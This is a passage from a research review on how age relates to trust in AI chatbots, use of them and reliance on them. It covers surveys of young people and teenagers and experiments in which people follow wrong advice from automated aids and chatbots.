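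For the full samples, differences of more than about four points are unlikely to be due to chance. Young people's excitement and hope about AI fell by much more than that in a year, and their anger rose by much more, but there was no detectable fall in how often they used it.

Even daily users became less positive. Their excitement fell by 18 points, to 44%, and their hopefulness by 11 points, to 38%. They are still much more positive than people who never use AI, of whom only 4% are excited. The year-to-year fall shows that regular use did not keep young people from sharing in the general decline in opinion, although the gap between daily users and non-users in a single survey might suggest that people warm to AI as they use it more.

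The evidence on trust is weaker. Only employed adults answered the trust questions, and a five-point change is within the margin of error for a group of that size. The surveys do show that trust in AI-assisted work was low in both years. But respondents had to choose between kinds of work, so someone who picked human work might still think AI-assisted work fairly reliable.

Gallup came closer to measuring deference in 2025, when it asked young American adults to choose between human and AI versions of five services at the same price, including a doctor and a financial adviser. At least two-thirds preferred the human version of each service. Among daily AI users, no more than 30% chose the AI version of any service.

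Another repeated survey supports the finding that young Americans' opinions of AI have worsened. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a series with Bentley University, reports that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in the next survey, then rose to 36% and to 47% in 2026. In the last year, the share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in this age group and from 31% to 27% among all adults. Neither question measures trust in a chatbot's answers.

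### Panels and trackers

Few panel studies of attitudes to AI exist so far. In the largest covered here, *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries three times. People with more trust in political institutions, especially the European Union, had more positive and fewer negative attitudes to AI. These attitudes were linked to lasting differences in political trust between people, so opinions of AI may partly reflect a broader outlook that existed before chatbots.

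*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed a much smaller panel of 114 people for over a year. They rated themselves as increasingly dependent on AI, while both their positive and their negative attitudes toward it weakened. The sample is too small to compare generations, but it shows that people can come to rely more on AI without becoming more enthusiastic about it.

Pew also draws its samples from a standing panel, so some people have probably answered its question more than once, but its published series compares age groups. Matching individuals' answers would show directly how many people under 30 changed their minds, and in which direction.

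Some researchers run frequent surveys with new respondents each time. *Support for AI Development* (2024), run by a self-funded researcher, has surveyed 11 new Americans every day since April 2024. Average support for further AI development had fallen by the end of May 2026. The respondents come from a website that pays people to take part in studies, so they may differ from other Americans, and 11 a day is too few to track each age group closely. But a daily survey can help show when within a year opinion changed, which an annual survey can't.

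In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) tracked attitudes to data and AI in four surveys between late 2021 and August 2024. Each had more than 4,000 online respondents, and about 200 people with very little digital experience took part by telephone. DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) reports that in the last survey, 18- to 34-year-olds were more optimistic than older people about what AI would do for society and for themselves. Young Americans were also the least concerned age group that August, shortly before American opinion shifted.

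It is unclear whether young Britons have followed young Americans. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports that in April 2026, 69% of people aged 16–29 were worried about the economic effects of AI job losses, the same share as in the general public. Among university students, 43% agreed that AI is good for humanity, compared with 24% of the public. Students don't represent all young people, and the questions differ from DSIT's, so the surveys can't be combined into one trend. They do suggest that young Americans' pessimism isn't an automatic result of growing up with AI.

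### Fear for jobs

Fear of losing work to AI is the most obvious explanation for the change among young Americans. Pew asked in August 2024 and June 2026 whether AI would lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years. The table compares changes in the answers with changes in concern over the same period.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | Change | Change in share more concerned than excited |
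|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 | +4 |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 | −9 |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 | 0 |

Concern grew more in age groups whose expectation of job losses grew more. This is suggestive at best, because there are only four groups and each has sampling error.

Expecting job losses isn't enough to make someone more concerned than excited about AI. In 2026, people aged 50–64 expected job losses about as often as under-30s did, but the share who were more concerned than excited was eight points lower. What people stand to lose may matter more. A 60-year-old accountant may be sure that AI will shrink the profession but expect to retire before it does, while a 22-year-old accounting student can't count on that.

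In Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski similarly suggested that anger may be rising because AI is worsening the job prospects of entry-level workers. He noted that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest. They had finished school before ChatGPT existed, so their anger fits a fear about jobs better than an effect of childhood exposure to chatbots.

Young people also worry about how AI affects their thinking and learning. In 2026, Gallup found that 42% of Gen Z thought AI would harm their ability to think carefully about information, and 80% thought it at least somewhat likely that using AI to work faster would make learning harder. The first worry is unlikely to have caused the recent change, because it was more common in 2025, at 49%. Disappointment is a more likely cause, since the share who believe AI helps them work faster fell by ten points. No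 survey described here tests these explanations against each other in the same people, so it is plausible but unproven that jobs are the main cause.

### Could the mood last?

If today's young adults are worried because they have had a difficult start to working life, they may become less worried once they have careers. If AI goes on to threaten workers of every age, older people may come to share their fears.

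A cohort effect would require the experience to have a lasting influence on people's attitudes. Fosse and Winship trace this idea to the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who argued in the 1920s that each cohort acquires values and beliefs that it carries until death. Politics may offer a parallel. *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* describes how differences in the popularity of successive presidents can produce lasting patterns of political attitudes by age. People who couldn't find a first job in the mid-2020s and blamed AI might similarly still be wary of it at 50.

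So far, opinions of AI look too changeable to count as a fixed outlook. Concern among under-30s has nearly doubled since 2022. Among people aged 50–64, it rose by 16 points in eight months, then fell by 12 over the next three years. But opinions may settle as the technology becomes familiar, so a lasting effect could still emerge.

Future surveys could detect such an effect without solving the whole identification problem. If wariness lasted only among people who were starting out in the mid-2020s, it would appear as a hump that moved up the age scale by one year every year. People aged about 28 to 39 would be more concerned than both younger and older adults in 2036, as would people aged about 38 to 49 in 2046. This greater wariness would be the opposite of the forecast for people who grow up with chatbots.

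## Who uses AI, for what, and how much they depend on it

Young American adults have become warier of AI, but they still use chatbots far more than people over 65 do. Across age groups, the biggest drop in use comes after 50.

### Chatbot use by age and purpose

The table uses data from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the February 2026 survey discussed earlier, to show the percentage of all American adults in each age group who use chatbots for each purpose. Bracketed figures are percentages of chatbot users only, calculated by dividing each percentage by the share of that age group who use chatbots at all. Because Pew rounds its results, the bracketed figures for the oldest group could be wrong by three or four points.

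| Use of chatbots | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At all, 2024 | 55 | 41 | 25 | 12 |
| At all, 2026 | 66 | 61 | 42 | 23 |
| Daily | 31 (47) | 34 (56) | 19 (45) | 7 (30) |
| To search for information | 54 (82) | 53 (87) | 37 (88) | 20 (87) |
| For fun | 33 (50) | 36 (59) | 20 (48) | 7 (30) |
| For medical advice | 27 (41) | 25 (41) | 17 (40) | 11 (48) |
| For news | 15 (23) | 17 (28) | 13 (31) | 8 (35) |
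| For emotional support or advice | 20 (30) | 13 (21) | 4 (10) | 2 (9) |
| For companionship | 7 (11) | 6 (10) | 2 (5) | 1 (4) |

People in their thirties and forties have nearly caught up with the youngest adults in chatbot use. In Pew's surveys, they were 14 points behind in 2024 and five points behind in 2026, and they are now at least as likely to use chatbots every day. Everyone in this group was at least 26 when ChatGPT came out, and only about a tenth of the group's birth years changed between the surveys, so most of the 20-point increase must have come from people who took up chatbots as adults. Pew changed its question slightly, from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever use one, but that is unlikely to explain the increase.

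This fits Altman's comparison with smartphones, which older people adopted later. Use among the oldest Americans nearly doubled, from 12% to 23%, but they trailed the youngest adults by 43 points in both years.

Age groups differ mostly in whether they use chatbots at all. Among people who do, older users are at least as likely as younger ones to ask for medical advice, where following a wrong answer could be dangerous. They are also somewhat more likely to get news from chatbots. Many older people also see AI answers outside chatbots, as 38% of those aged 65 and over read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results.

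Emotional support is the clearest exception. Adults under 30 are ten times as likely as those 65 and over to seek it from a chatbot, and about three times as likely when only chatbot users are compared. Young adults may have more upheaval in their lives and need this support less as they settle down, or they may be forming a lasting habit.

### Teenagers and companion apps

Today's teenagers are the first people to have had chatbots since early adolescence or before. Pew surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025 and found that 64% used chatbots, about the same share as among adults under 30 (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*). Among the teenagers, 57% had used them to search for information and 54% to get help with schoolwork. One in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, while 45% had never used one for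 schoolwork.

12% of the teenagers had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, compared with 20% of adults under 30. If growing up with chatbots made people more likely to turn to them for comfort, one might expect teenagers to do so at least as often as young adults. But the surveys took place about five months apart, and Pew recruited the teenagers through their parents, which may have made some of them reluctant to admit using chatbots this way.

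*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports much higher use. In this survey of 1,060 teenagers of the same ages by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's media use, 72% had used an "AI companion" at least once and 52% did so at least a few times a month. The survey described companions as digital friends or characters, such as those on Character.AI and Replika, but also counted ChatGPT when someone used it as a companion. The researchers told respondents that the survey was not about homework helpers, but 46% still said they used or saw companions as a tool or program. Robb told Education Week (2025) that a lot of teenagers were probably using companions even if confusion about the term had inflated the numbers a little.

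The two surveys agree much better on specific uses. A third of the teenagers in the Common Sense survey used companions for some kind of social interaction or relationship, including 18% who practised conversation, 9% who treated one as a friend and 8% who used one for romance or flirting. Twelve percent used them for emotional or mental health support, the same share as in Pew's survey. The 72% figure is therefore a poor measure of how many teenagers confide in a chatbot.

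Teenagers' trust in AI companions was limited. Robb and Mann found that 23% trusted the information or advice from companions "quite a bit" or "completely", 27% trusted it "somewhat", and 50% trusted it a little or not at all. These figures include teenagers who had never used a companion, so trust among users may be higher. Even if everyone in the trusting 23% was a regular user, another 29% of all teenagers used companions regularly while trusting their advice no more than somewhat. Many of them may not have needed to trust it, since entertainment was the most common reason for using a companion.

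Among teenagers, 27% of those aged 13–14 trusted the advice, compared with 20% of those aged 15–17. As with adults, a single survey can't distinguish an age effect from a cohort effect.

Common Sense Media has since begun a new series of surveys, which covers AI more broadly and includes younger children. The first, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), questioned 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, rising from 29% at ages 9–12 to 48% at 16–17. The overall figure is much higher than 12%, partly because it includes children who do so less than once a month. Only 13% did so every week.

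Some children used AI for personal matters, but few preferred it to people. In the survey, 5% of children said they would turn to a chatbot first to discuss their feelings, and 5% would do so for decisions about their future. For questions about their health or body, 12% chose a chatbot and 73% a trusted adult. Chatbots were a more common first choice for schoolwork, chosen by 38% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 14% of children aged 9–12.

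Teenagers also doubt that AI is better than people at most tasks. About half of those in Pew's survey thought it would make worse hiring decisions than humans, and only 15% thought it would make better ones. More of them expected AI to be worse than humans at medical diagnosis than expected it to be better. The reverse was true only for teaching a skill.

Teenagers are more hopeful than young adults about how AI will affect their own lives. Asked about the next 20 years, 36% of teenagers expected AI to have a positive effect on them and 15% a negative one. A few months later, the figures for adults under 30 were 20% and 37%. Some of this difference may disappear when the teenagers start looking for work.

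### What company records show and miss

Survey respondents may forget how they use AI or be embarrassed to say, but companies can count the messages people send. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a large study by its economists and David Deming of Harvard. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, the researchers drew a random sample of 1.58 million messages that adults sent between May 2024 and July 2025.

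Gizmodo reports that users aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the ChatGPT messages studied, and that the share of messages about work rose with age. Users aged 66 and over were an exception. Only 16% of their messages were about work, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, probably because most of them had retired.

The 46% figure is a share of messages, so it doesn't show how many of ChatGPT's users are young. A student who sends 50 short messages in an evening counts as much as 50 people who send one each. The figure also relies on the ages that users give, and it will overstate young people's share if they are more willing to state their age. The study left out users under 18, so it has no data on the teenagers who matter most to the forecast, except for any who claimed to be adults.

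It also left out accounts that employers provide. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that data from consumer plans understate use at work and in education. A 50-year-old who uses AI all day on a company account would not appear in the data. People who use other companies' chatbots, some of which have older users, would not appear either. In Pew's survey, people aged 50–64 were about as likely as those under 30 to use Microsoft's Copilot (19% and 17%) but much less likely to use ChatGPT (37% and 61%).

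OpenAI reports that growth in consumer use broadened across age groups in the first three months of 2026, so the 46% from the earlier study may be out of date.

A more basic limitation is that message records show use, which is only part of reliance. A record may show that someone asked about a painkiller, but not whether she took the drug, called a pharmacist or ignored the answer.

### Signs of dependence

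Common Sense Media asked children who used AI whether it would be hard to go without it for a month, whether they had difficulty with homework when they couldn't use it, and whether they sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do. The researchers counted certain answers as signs of dependence, and 29% of the children gave at least one. The share rose with age, from 25% at 9–12 to 28% at 13–15 and 36% at 16–17.

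Older children use AI more often, which may partly explain why more of them show signs of dependence. Among daily users, 52% showed at least one sign, compared with 10% of those who used AI less than once a month. If only frequency of use mattered, about 26% of the youngest group and 31% of the oldest would show a sign, a gap of five points instead of the actual eleven. The rest of the gap might come from harder schoolwork or longer experience with AI.

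These questions also set a low bar for dependence. Many adults would find it hard to give up email for a month, and few people would call that a disorder. A better sign of lost independence might be whether children have stopped trying to answer questions themselves. Of the children who used AI, 77% said they usually tried to find an answer themselves before turning to it. Among daily users, 65% said so.

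Children may also overestimate AI's abilities. In the same survey, 42% thought AI could tell true things from false ones, 35% thought it couldn't, and 23% didn't know. Common Sense Media counts the first answer as a mistake, but some children who gave it may have a reasonable view of AI, because chatbots can often recognise false statements, though not reliably enough to be trusted unchecked. Adults did not answer these questions, so the results can't show that children are more credulous or more dependent than their parents.

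#### Gerlich's study of critical thinking

*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) surveyed 666 people in the UK and interviewed 50 of them. Participants aged 17–25 used AI tools more than those aged 46 and over, did more "cognitive offloading" (using an external aid to do mental work such as remembering or solving a problem), and scored lower on critical thinking. Across the whole sample, people who used AI more tended to have lower critical thinking scores.

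Gerlich interprets this as AI use leading to offloading, which weakens critical thinking. A mediation analysis supported this interpretation, attributing more than half of the association between AI use and critical thinking to offloading. But this kind of analysis assumes an order of causes, and the data can't show which came first because everyone answered the questionnaire only once.

The causation could be reversed, with people who dislike hard thinking choosing to use AI more. Common Sense Media found that 56% of children who had trouble concentrating on school assignments used AI for schoolwork every week, compared with 45% of other children. Some of the children in the first group probably had trouble concentrating before they used a chatbot.

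Another factor, such as education, could also cause both. Almost half the participants in Gerlich's study had doctorates, and more educated people had higher critical-thinking scores. The youngest group may have scored lower because they had not finished their education, in which case their scores would rise as they got older. The study's main regression includes education but not age, so it doesn't show how much of the age difference would remain among equally educated people.

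The measurements are also a problem, because none of the five questions about offloading mentions AI. They cover search engines, smartphones and other digital devices, and one is about whether technology has made finding information faster. Someone who sets phone reminders and looks up train times on Google could score highly without ever using a chatbot. Even the questions about AI use give virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples.

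The critical-thinking score comes from people's descriptions of their own habits. Gerlich says the questionnaire draws on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, which gives people problems to reason through, but the published questionnaire contains no such problems. People report, for example, how often they evaluate their sources and how confident they are that they can spot fake news, so a confident person with poor judgement would score well.

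Four of the eight questions about critical thinking are about doubting or checking information from AI. A person who accepts AI's answers therefore gets a lower score, even if they reason well about everything else. This could produce a negative correlation between AI use and "critical thinking" without any loss of ability.

The numbers also contain unexplained inconsistencies. One table gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49, and the next gives it as −0.68. In the regression, people who relied more on AI for decisions had higher critical-thinking scores once the other factors were controlled for, which is hard to reconcile with Gerlich's explanation. Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a table that duplicated another and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. But the corrected article still gives identical figures for the effect of education on critical-thinking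 scores and on time spent on demanding mental activities.

Gerlich's sample is a poor basis for claims about generations. It was recruited through social media and included only 110 people aged 17–25, the youngest of whom were about 15 when ChatGPT came out. Gerlich acknowledges that the answers were self-reported and the sample may be biased, and recommends experiments and studies that follow people over time. Randomly assigning some people to use AI for several months and then testing everyone's reasoning without AI would give much better evidence.

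#### Similar trust among users of all ages

In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) found little difference by age in trust or in the use of AI for companionship. In June 2026, Zou, who works for the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month.

| Age | Respondents | Trust AI | Use it for companionship |
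|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 265 | 35% | 34% |
| 25–34 | 621 | 30% | 36% |
| 35–44 | 559 | 34% | 38% |
| 45–54 | 319 | 30% | 33% |
| 55–64 | 163 | 39% | 36% |
| 65 and over | 72 | 39% | 28% |

The margins of error are about 11 points for the oldest group and 6 for the youngest, so a moderate difference in either direction is possible. But there is no sign that young users trust AI more than older ones.

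This is compatible with the Melbourne study, in which younger adults were more willing to trust AI, because that study included people who don't use AI and Zou's didn't. A 70-year-old who distrusts AI can easily avoid chatbots and would then be missing from Zou's sample, whereas a 20-year-old with the same doubts may use one because her classmates do. If 66% of young people use AI and 35% of those users trust it, then 23% of all young people use and trust AI. If 23% of old people use it and 39% of those users trust it, then only 9% of all old people do both.

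Zou's companionship figures are harder to reconcile with Pew's. Dividing Pew's figures by the number of users suggests that about 11% of chatbot users under 30 and 4% of those 65 and over use chatbots for companionship, far lower shares than Zou found. Zou recruited respondents from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and its members may use AI in more ways than typical users do. Older members may differ especially from others their age. The two surveys may also have described companionship differently.

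Age made more difference to whether people used AI for work or study and to how they handled privacy. The share who used it for work or study fell by about six percentage points with each decade of age. The oldest users were about half as likely as the youngest to know whether their assistant's maker trained its models on their conversations. They were just as concerned about their data but took fewer steps to protect it.

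### Relying on AI without trusting it

*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) found that relying on AI did not go with trusting it among eight graduate students in computer science. In interviews lasting more than an hour, the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. Some explanations were correct and others contained mistakes. The students first saw them without labels, then with human or AI labels that were sometimes swapped.

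The students trusted their teaching assistants, who knew the subject and where students usually struggled, but avoided asking them for help for fear of looking stupid or being a nuisance. They distrusted AI, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but used it heavily because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One student who called AI terrible at maths said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

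Eight students in one field can't show how common this is, and the researchers relied on the students' accounts of their habits instead of observing them. Still, the explanation is plausible. If young Americans use AI for convenience, privacy or lack of an alternative, that would explain why larger surveys find them both the age group most pessimistic about AI and among its heaviest users. It would also explain why Gen Z's weekly use held steady in Gallup's results even though excitement fell sharply.

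Forecasts of reliance based on trust surveys could therefore be too high or too low. If young people came to trust AI less, they would not necessarily rely on it less. Older people could come to rely on it more without trusting it more, for example if their bank replaced its telephone helpline with a chatbot. Trust might still affect what people do with AI's answers. One of the students said she used AI more than she probably should, but that she could check its answers privately. People who rely on AI while doubting it have a reason to check its answers, although they may not have the time or knowledge to do so.

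If Pal and colleagues are right, making AI more accurate or teaching students about its mistakes would change their trust in AI more than their reliance on it. Letting students ask teaching assistants questions anonymously might reduce their reliance on AI without changing their opinion of it.

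## Experiments on following wrong machine advice in younger and older adults

Surveys and company records can show how much people trust and use AI, but not whether they follow it when it is wrong. Experiments can show this because the experimenters decide which advice will be wrong. If young people defer to AI more than older people do, they should follow more of its wrong advice.

Experiments have not consistently shown which age group is more likely to follow wrong machine advice. Several conducted before chatbots found that older adults, rather than younger ones, depended too much on machines. The few chatbot experiments that compare age groups have produced conflicting results.

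### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An error of *commission* is doing the wrong thing because a system advised it. An error of *omission* is failing to act because the system gave no warning.

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on patient safety, describes an error of commission in a hospital. A patient's medication record correctly listed Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, but the screen of the ward's automated dispensing cabinet showed diltiazem, a heart drug with a similar name. The nurse noticed the difference, assumed the screen was right, and gave the patient diltiazem. The mistake was discovered the next morning, when the patient had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

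An error of omission could happen if the cabinet normally warned about dangerous drug combinations but once failed to, and the nurse assumed the drugs were safe together because no warning appeared. Experiments with alarms can test for both kinds of error. Most chatbot experiments test only for errors of commission, because the chatbot always gives an answer for people to accept or reject.

### How experimenters measure overreliance

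To measure overreliance, experimenters give people advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often they follow the right and wrong advice separately. The total is not enough because two groups could each follow an AI system's advice on 70 of 100 questions, when the system is right on about 80, and still differ in how often they follow its wrong answers.

| | Follows right advice (80 questions) | Follows wrong advice (20 questions) | Total |
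|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 64 (80%) | 6 (30%) | 70 |
| Group B | 56 (70%) | 14 (70%) | 70 |

Group B follows wrong advice more than twice as often as group A. It also rejects right advice more often, on 24 questions compared with 16 for group A. A researcher who knew only how often each group followed advice overall would see no difference between them.

A group may also follow more wrong advice simply because it follows more advice of every kind. This happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which AI advice was right three-quarters of the time. People followed 68% of the right advice and 56% of the wrong advice when it was presented one way, and 77% and 65% when it was presented another way. The second presentation made them hardly any better at telling when the AI was wrong.

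Raees and Papangelis count reliance on AI as "appropriate" if people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. An age group could therefore overrely on AI because it is readier to follow advice or because it is worse at spotting mistakes. The forecast about people who grow up with chatbots is mainly about readiness to follow advice.

### Experiments before chatbots

McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, asked 45 young and 45 elderly adults to screen simulated X-ray images of luggage. Some of them had an automated aid that flagged 90% of the bags it should have flagged, but also 25% of those it shouldn't have. The aid made the young adults better at telling the two kinds of bag apart but didn't help the elderly adults, which suggests that the elderly adults underused it. Distrust doesn't seem to be the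 reason, because both age groups thought the aid was about equally reliable.

Rovira, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*. They reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that older adults tend to trust and depend on automation too much, and suffer more when it fails. They suggest that the cause may be poorer working memory, which is the ability to keep information in mind while using it. Poor working memory might make it harder to notice an error, remember how often the system has failed, or think of an alternative to its advice.

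Direct tests have not clearly supported poor working memory as the explanation for overreliance. In one experiment on older adults, those with better working memory performed better when the automation was right, but everyone performed poorly when it was wrong. If poor working memory were the main reason for overreliance, those with better working memory should have performed better when the automation was wrong.

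*Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) found that older adults could adjust to an imperfect system but needed more time. Participants operated a simulated farm vehicle and did a manual tracking task while an automated system warned them of possible collisions. Sanchez measured their reliance on the system with and without an alarm, and varied whether its errors came early, late or throughout. Older adults were as willing as younger ones to use automation reliable enough to reduce their workload.

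Older adults' slower adjustment might explain why experiments disagree. In a short experiment, an older person may not have time to learn how good an aid is, and so may look too reliant if they start out trusting a bad one, or too sceptical if they start out ignoring a good one. After a week with the aid, the same person might do better than either result suggests.

The workload of the task may also affect reliance. In *Type of automation failure* (2004), a thesis on automated decision aids, older and younger participants trusted the aids about equally but relied on them to different degrees, as in the luggage experiment. The thesis attributes the difference in reliance to differences in how demanding they found the task.

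#### Trust in automated vehicles

Research on cars conflicts on whether older or younger adults trust automation more. Rovira and colleagues describe an opinion survey in which 41% of older adults, but only 21% of younger adults, would be very concerned about riding in a fully self-driving car if no other vehicles were available. In experiments with simpler driving aids, however, older adults tended to be more trusting than younger adults. Survey answers about a hypothetical car may reflect feelings about giving up driving more than willingness to believe a warning light.

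Rovira and colleagues asked 86 younger adults and 52 older adults to read eight short stories about self-driving cars and rate how much they would trust the car in each one. In some stories the car failed, for example by driving through a road closure. The age groups did not differ in their overall trust, but younger adults lowered their ratings more when the car failed.

*The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* reports an experiment on the signals that automated vehicles display to pedestrians. Older participants trusted the signals more than younger ones did, with an average rating of 5.17 against 4.29. Trust rose after participants saw the signals work and fell below its starting level after they saw them malfunction. The size of these changes did not clearly differ between the age groups.

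The purpose of a machine also affects who trusts it. Pak and Rovira (2017) compared several kinds of consumer automation in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*. Older adults trusted automation in transport more than in any other area, and more than younger adults did. Rovira and colleagues suggest this may be because older people have more to lose if they can no longer get around on their own.

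On balance, these experiments provide little support for the idea that younger adults are more likely than older adults to follow wrong machine advice. But participants used alarms and aids that performed a single task, whereas a chatbot can answer almost any question and give reasons for its answer, even a wrong one.

### Shaw and Nave's experiments with a faulty chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), by Shaw and Nave of the Wharton business school, reports experiments in which people often accepted a chatbot's wrong answers. The 1,372 participants tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

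Participants could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, people without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with a chatbot solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong. Those with a chatbot were more confident than those without one (77% versus 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

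Across the experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73% of the time. They solved the puzzle correctly 20% of the time and gave a different wrong answer the other 7%. Shaw and Nave call accepting the chatbot's wrong answer "cognitive surrender", meaning that people let the AI's answer replace their own reasoning. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave contrasts this with using a calculator, which does part of the work while the person stays in charge of the reasoning.

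The 73% figure overstates how often the chatbot changed people's answers. It leaves out the puzzles on which people did not consult the chatbot, about half of the total. More importantly, the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people were likely to think of themselves, so a participant who answered "10 cents" after the chatbot did may have already believed it.

The first experiment allows an estimate of the chatbot's own effect. When its answer was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.3 points, but people consulted it on only 52.8% of those puzzles. If it had no effect on the others, it changed a net 27% or so of answers from right to wrong on the puzzles where people consulted it (14.3 ÷ 0.528). That is a large effect, but only about a third of the 80% rate at which people accepted its wrong answers.

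Right answers from the chatbot also raised scores by more (25 points) than wrong ones lowered them (14 points). If people kept using the chatbot in the same way, it would raise their scores overall as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave had to instruct the chatbot to make these mistakes, so participants who had found chatbots good at puzzles had some reason to believe it.

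#### The effect of time, money and feedback

The next two experiments tested whether circumstances change how people use the chatbot. In one, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In the other, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The table covers only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

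| | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Second: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Second: 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Third: no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Third: reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

Monetary reward and feedback together made people much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People also followed slightly more of the right answers, so they did not simply become more suspicious. The experiment can't show whether the reward or the feedback mattered more. In the second experiment, the time limit had no clear effect on how well people told right answers from wrong ones, since the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

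These results suggest that overreliance depends at least partly on the situation. The same kind of person who accepts a wrong answer in an unpaid puzzle may check it when a mistake has consequences and they can see the result. People at work often have a strong reason to be right but may not learn for months whether they were, so their behaviour could fall between these two cases.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people with access to AI advice almost stopped saying "I don't know", even though the advice was usually wrong. When accuracy earned no reward, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right. Some of them must have given up correct answers they knew or could have worked out, which is deference in the strict sense. Rewarding accuracy made people seek advice less and admit ignorance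 more, but they still admitted it much less often than people without AI.

#### What the results imply about age

Shaw and Nave did not test whether age made a difference, and they list it as a question for future research. They did find that people who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI (roughly the difference between an average person and someone at the edge of the top sixth) had about four times the odds of accepting a wrong answer instead of correcting it. The odds were almost two-thirds lower among people who scored one standard deviation higher on reasoning ability, and about half as high among those who scored one standard deviation higher on enjoyment of thinking.

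These predictors suggest opposite effects of age. Younger adults were more willing to trust AI in the Melbourne survey, which would lead them to accept more wrong answers. But scores on tests of reasoning and memory tend to fall with age, which would make older adults more likely to accept wrong answers. Researchers have to test both age groups to find out which effect is stronger.

### Chatbot experiments that compare age groups

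Younger people did worse in one of the experiments that compared age groups. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 people AI answers with persuasive explanations, some of which supported wrong answers. Younger participants were among the most susceptible to the misleading explanations, while older ones were more sceptical and relied more on their own knowledge. Of the experiments described here, this one supports the forecast's first premise most directly, although it measured how much people trusted wrong answers, not what they would have done with them outside the experiment.

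#### Changing moral judgements in Japan

An experiment at Kobe University suggests the opposite. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) presented two moral dilemmas to 56 students aged 19–28 and 74 people aged 65–83. In the first, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and participants judged whether it is appropriate to pull a switch that diverts it towards one person. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

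After participants answered, the researchers showed them a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument for the opposite view. Participants read the argument aloud and then judged the dilemma again. The table gives the percentage who changed sides.

| Dilemma | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% |

Older people changed sides more often in both dilemmas, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 8% of the time if age had no effect). They also moved further along the six-point scale in the switch dilemma, a statistically significant difference. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in their general trust in AI, and older people had been more confident in their first answers.

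The dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so changing sides was not overreliance. It was not necessarily deference either, since participants may have found the argument convincing. The experiment also had no group that read the same arguments from a human, so older participants may be more open to any argument, or more eager to please an experimenter who has just reminded them of their first answer.

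#### Scepticism about correct answers

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, studied a wider range of ages. They showed 1,485 American adults a simulated chatbot's answers to 20 questions about cooking, travel, careers, health and medication. Members of Gen Z, then aged 18–26, rated the system less trustworthy and its answers less accurate than average. Baby boomers, aged 58–77, also gave lower accuracy ratings, while the two generations in between gave higher ones.

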